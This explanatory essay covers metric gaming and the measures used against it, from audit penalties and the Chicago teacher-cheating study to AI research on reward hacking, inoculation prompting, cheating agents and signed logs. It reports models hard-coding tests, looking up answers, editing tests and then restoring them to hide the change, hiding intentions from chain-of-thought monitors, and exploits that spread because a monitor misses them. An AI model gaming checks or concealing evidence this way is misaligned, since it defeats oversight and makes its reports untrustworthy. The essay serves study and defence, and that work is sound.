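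A manager could choose the criteria after the work is done and ignore any measure that someone has gamed. This delays feedback and lets the manager favour friends. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the measure undecided, such as the weights, and asking an outsider to decide it.

A principal can also reward people for reaching a standard instead of for every extra point, but even this can backfire. Manheim cites the legal limit on airline crews' duty hours, which airlines came to treat as a target, so that crews may now be more overworked than before anyone counted their hours.

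Manheim supports this advice with argument and examples, not experiments. Most of the options weaken the motive for gaming by making it less reliably rewarding, but gaming remains possible.

### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose gaming a measure gains an agent 10, and an auditor catches one case in twenty. If an agent who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty F, gaming brings in on average

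0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × F.

This is negative only if F is more than 190. In general, with a gain of g and a probability of detection p, the penalty must exceed g(1 − p)/p. A penalty just over 90 is enough if the auditor catches one case in ten, and just over 10 is enough if she catches half.

The penalty has to be larger if the auditor also wrongly accuses honest agents. If she accuses 1 per cent of them, each loses 0.01 × F on average, and the penalty F has to exceed 237.5 to make gaming the worse choice. Honest agents then lose more than 2 each on average, which may make some of them leave.

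The calculation assumes that agents know the odds and that the principal can collect the penalty. It can also fail when the agent is a program in training. Suppose the program has two exploits, each worth 10 points more than an honest attempt. A monitor always catches the one that edits the tests and never catches the one that looks up the answer. At first, 19 of every 20 exploits are edits, so the monitor catches 95 per cent of them, and a penalty of 190 points seems far more than enough. But training adjusts each behaviour according to its own score. Edits lose points and disappear, while lookups still earn 10 extra points and spread, however large the penalty. Eventually the monitor catches nothing, and the developer may conclude that the exploits have stopped.

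If the auditor picked attempts at random and could recognise any exploit, the arithmetic would work in training too, because every exploit would have the same chance of a penalty. A penalty for one exploit might also discourage others if the program generalises from it, but a developer can't count on that. Ghosh (2026) reports in *Truthgate* that Bowen Baker and others found in 2025 that training a model too hard against a monitor that read its chain of thought taught it to hide its intentions while it kept using exploits.

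Developers can add penalties as they discover new exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that this let training continue longer and produced better answers in counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on the exploits found did not prevent reward hacking. The penalties can't stop an exploit before it appears, as the paper acknowledges, so some training will already have rewarded it.

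### Teachers who changed the answers

Each spring, roughly 100,000 pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The results helped decide which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. Some teachers and administrators raised the scores by erasing pupils' wrong answers and filling in the right ones.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two statistical signs of teacher cheating. One was a class whose scores rose sharply in one year and then grew little or fell in the next, because pupils can't carry forward knowledge they never had. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. Jacob and Levitt estimated the probability of each answer from the pupil's earlier scores and background.

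Across most classes, strange answers and large swings in scores were almost unrelated, but large swings were much more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that serious cases occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of the school system, gave Jacob and Levitt a chance to test whether this inference was right. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe how the schools retested 117 classes three to four weeks after the original test, using a different version of the test and specially trained staff to guard the answer sheets. The next year's scores did not exist yet, so the researchers chose suspect classes mainly by their answers and that year's gains. They also included classes with large gains but ordinary answers, and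 some chosen at random.

A typical pupil gained about 15 points a year. These are the average changes in reading between the original test and the retest:

| Class | Change on the retest |
|---|---|
| Strange answers and large gains | −16.2 |
| Strange answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusation of cheating | −6.8 |
| Large gains with ordinary answers | Slight rise |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | −2.3 |

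The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in a few weeks. Staff had told pupils that the retest would not affect them, so lower effort might explain some of the fall, but it should have lowered the other classes' scores as much. The maths results were less clear. Suspected classes lost more than 10 points, while classes with large gains but ordinary answers lost 3.3.

The retest is strong evidence that most of the flagged classes had inflated scores, but it gives less information about how many cheats the method missed. As Jacob and Levitt point out, a clever teacher could evade the method by changing only a few answers on each sheet and changing different questions for different pupils. A guarded retest would still expose her, because it doesn't depend on how she cheated, but it costs far more than a computer search. The budget covered at most 120 classes, including controls,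 while the researchers estimated that about 200 cheated each year. Some principals and parents also refused to allow a retest.

The statistics could reveal cheating, but deterring it required punishment, and Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to disciplinary action. If 200 classes a year had cheated throughout that decade, the chance of punishment was about one in 2,000, so the penalty would have had to be about 2,000 times the gain to deter cheating. After the retest, the schools began investigating 29 classrooms. Guarding the original test as closely as the retest would have removed the opportunity to cheat this way.

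### Telling a model that it may cheat

A developer who can't catch every exploit in training may still be able to change what a model learns from them. In *inoculation prompting*, she rewrites the training instructions to ask for the exploit. If the courier company's instructions had asked for code that worked only on the tested parcels, a model that special-cased those weights would have been following instructions. The developer hopes the model learns to special-case only when asked.

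Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programming answers that were all hard-coded to pass the visible test. When the training instructions asked for such code and later instructions did not, the model hard-coded less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers without the request. With two of the four wordings of the request, it also solved more problems than it had before training, probably because the bad answers still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

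The wording can matter a great deal. In a related experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the strength of this effect correlated with how well a prompt worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The method didn't help with the small Qwen model, which none of the prompts had induced to cheat before training.

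Those models learned by imitating examples. In the exploitable environment of *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated almost every time when the training instructions hinted at the exploit, but almost never after the hint was removed.

But a model that has linked misconduct to a prompt may misbehave again when given a similar one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, inoculated models against several kinds of bad training data, including insecure code. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the researchers restored the training prompt or used harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. An instruction not to hard-code answers might therefore lead an inoculated model to hard-code them, although these experiments were about broader misconduct. Training a model on its own answers, or on answers that included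 reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The same study shows how a standard test can give false reassurance. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. On ordinary questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, a format resembling the insecure code in its training data, the rate was 22.3 per cent.

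Researchers have tried to make the trigger harder to activate. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label that ordinary typed text can't reproduce. On two of three models, the label removed most of the hard-coding that ordinary inoculation prompts could still bring back. But typed descriptions of hard-coding still revived it on two of the three. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which also uses an invented term, every cue that resembled the training prompt increased misconduct.

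Testers may at least be able to look for triggers more systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt revives more of the behaviour when it produces internal activity in the model closer to what the training prompt produced. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. Inoculation weakens the motive under ordinary instructions, but it doesn't remove or reveal any exploits.

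### Telling an agent not to cheat

Forbidding cheating when assigning the task takes much less work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles in which an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text. The agents could search the internet, which has solutions to many such puzzles. One set of instructions did not mention cheating. A standard version told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the system's files. A severe version listed forbidden actions and warned of monitoring and automatic failure.

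| | No mention of cheating | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 went from 11 passes with cheating to none. Despite the paper's title, one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, never cheated, but it also solved almost nothing.

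The warnings may not have improved the agents' work, even though honest passes rose. A model that could solve a puzzle but looked up the answer got no credit for an honest pass, so honest passes would rise as soon as it stopped looking. Total passes fell slightly. Some of the searches in the first column were not disobedience, because nobody had told those agents that they couldn't look for a solution. The instructions may have worked partly by explaining the task.

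Under the severe version, eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating. Web searches for answers fell from 161 tasks to 25, but attempts to read answers from the agent's own system rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this for the first time. In seven cases, an agent mentioned the rule before breaking it, which is fairly clear evidence of metric gaming.

Each model tried every puzzle only once per set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's result by about four puzzles out of 23, so small differences between models mean little. The large overall fall is more reliable. But the severe version combined a threat with a more detailed list, so the study can't show which mattered.

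### A record the agent cannot edit

A principal can't tell from an instruction whether the agent obeyed it, and the agent's own log is weak evidence if the agent can rewrite it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh confined each coding agent to an isolated part of a computer. Software that the agent couldn't reach recorded every command and added a digital signature, so anyone could detect later changes to the record. When the agent stopped, the outside software copied its files and ran hidden tests on them.

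The agents faced programming puzzles from ImpossibleBench that they could pass only by violating the written description. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. In every case, they passed by special-casing the wrong test. Keeping the hidden tests out of reach had blocked one way of gaming the check, but it didn't prevent special-casing.

Ghosh also compared ways of detecting the cheating, using 55 cases. Fixed rules that searched the record found 27, while an AI judge found all 55, even when it read only the agent's final report. The record was more useful when an agent had removed the evidence. In three runs, Sonnet changed a test so that its code would pass, ran it, and then restored the original, so the finished files showed no sign of the change.

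In a staged demonstration, a scripted agent sent out a secret password and deleted the evidence from its own transcript. A simple checker that read the transcript found nothing wrong, but the signed record still contained the commands. When Sonnet had the same opportunity in 40 runs, it never altered its transcript. The record protects against a kind of deception that Ghosh did not observe in a real model.

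Asking the agents what they had done also worked surprisingly well. When Ghosh asked for a final report, they admitted the special case in all 55 runs. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 runs. Ghosh had invited the agents to report "anything they should know", and an agent under more pressure might say less. If developers penalised admissions in training, they would also be rewarding agents for staying silent.

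Adding a single sentence also reduced cheating. On the same 60 puzzles, Sonnet cheated 22 times with no added sentence, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would check for cheating, and 6 times when told that a person would review the work. It also cheated 6 times when told "This session is recorded", and once when given the rule "Do not special-case tests to make them pass". Its success on the ordinary puzzles hardly changed.

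None of these sentences threatened a penalty, and the most effective one didn't mention detection, so weighing the chance of being caught against the penalty can't fully explain the result. Ghosh then gave Sonnet an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 puzzles, compared with 6 in a parallel group that had only the recording notice. It never used the extra tool to write the cheating code, so the notice had not simply moved the cheating out of sight.

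The added sentences seem to weaken the motive to cheat, while the record only shows that cheating happened. One researcher gathered the evidence with his own logging tool, testing models from one company on short puzzles in which one kind of cheating dominated. The AI judge was Sonnet 5.5, the model that had done most of the cheating.

### When checking becomes the hard part

Checks use time and computing power that could go into the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares 17 ways to make coding agents check what they have done. Instructions and reminders did not make the models produce more text, but they brought only modest improvements. Checks that could reject an agent's claim to have finished sometimes helped more, but they raised text output to 1.48 to 1.76 times the baseline.

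In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team argues that checking may come to limit what coding agents can learn. Programmers have usually found it easier to check a solution than to produce one. The team thinks this is reversing, because agents can now write large programs quickly while people still struggle to specify everything they want. Automated tests are quick to run and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what a user wants. An AI judge can consider more of it, but a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Expert reviewers can consider more still and are harder to fool, but they are far too slow to score every attempt.

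In the team's work on web pages, when an AI judge scored the code and pictures of the finished page, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that watched recordings of software clicking through the page avoided this. An earlier judge, which scored pages against a checklist, ranked eight models in much the same order as people did but agreed with them on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons. This low agreement matters more for training than for ranking, because training rewards individual attempts.

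For software repairs, the Qwen team had already removed later versions of the code and cut off the internet where a task didn't need it. With these safeguards in place, attempts in which agents tampered with the tests passed 47 per cent of the time, against an average of 60. Agents may have tampered mostly when a task was going badly, so the lower rate doesn't prove that tampering no longer helped. But attempts in which agents retrieved a finished solution passed 72 per cent of the time, which suggests that cheating still helped where the safeguards hadn't blocked it.

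The team then added a monitor that penalised suspicious actions during training. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read samples of the agents' work and added any new exploits to the monitor's list. Across three sets of software bugs, passes that used a listed exploit fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent of attempts, while passes without a listed exploit rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent.

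These figures come from the same monitor that set the penalties. If the agents had learned an exploit that was not on its list, the monitor would have counted the result as an honest pass. Held-out tests like SpecBench's would not settle this, because a copied fix would pass them too. A better check would be to run both versions of the model without access to the internet or to later code, as Cursor did with its agents. The monitor weakens the motive to use exploits it recognises, and the reviewer reveals some new ones, but neither makes an exploit impossible.

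The team claims more broadly that no fixed scoring method can stay effective as models improve. Its experiments support only the conclusion that better checks helped these models, and the theory it cites doesn't prove the broader claim either. Skalse and colleagues showed that most proxies can be hacked in principle, not that training will always find a way to hack them. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it does what its user wants. A programmer can still prove that a particular program meets a precise specification, but most software has no such specification, and users provide little of the missing information. In the team's records of real coding sessions, only 3.5 per cent of users' replies after the opening request expressed approval, 20 per cent expressed disapproval, and the rest gave no clear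 verdict.
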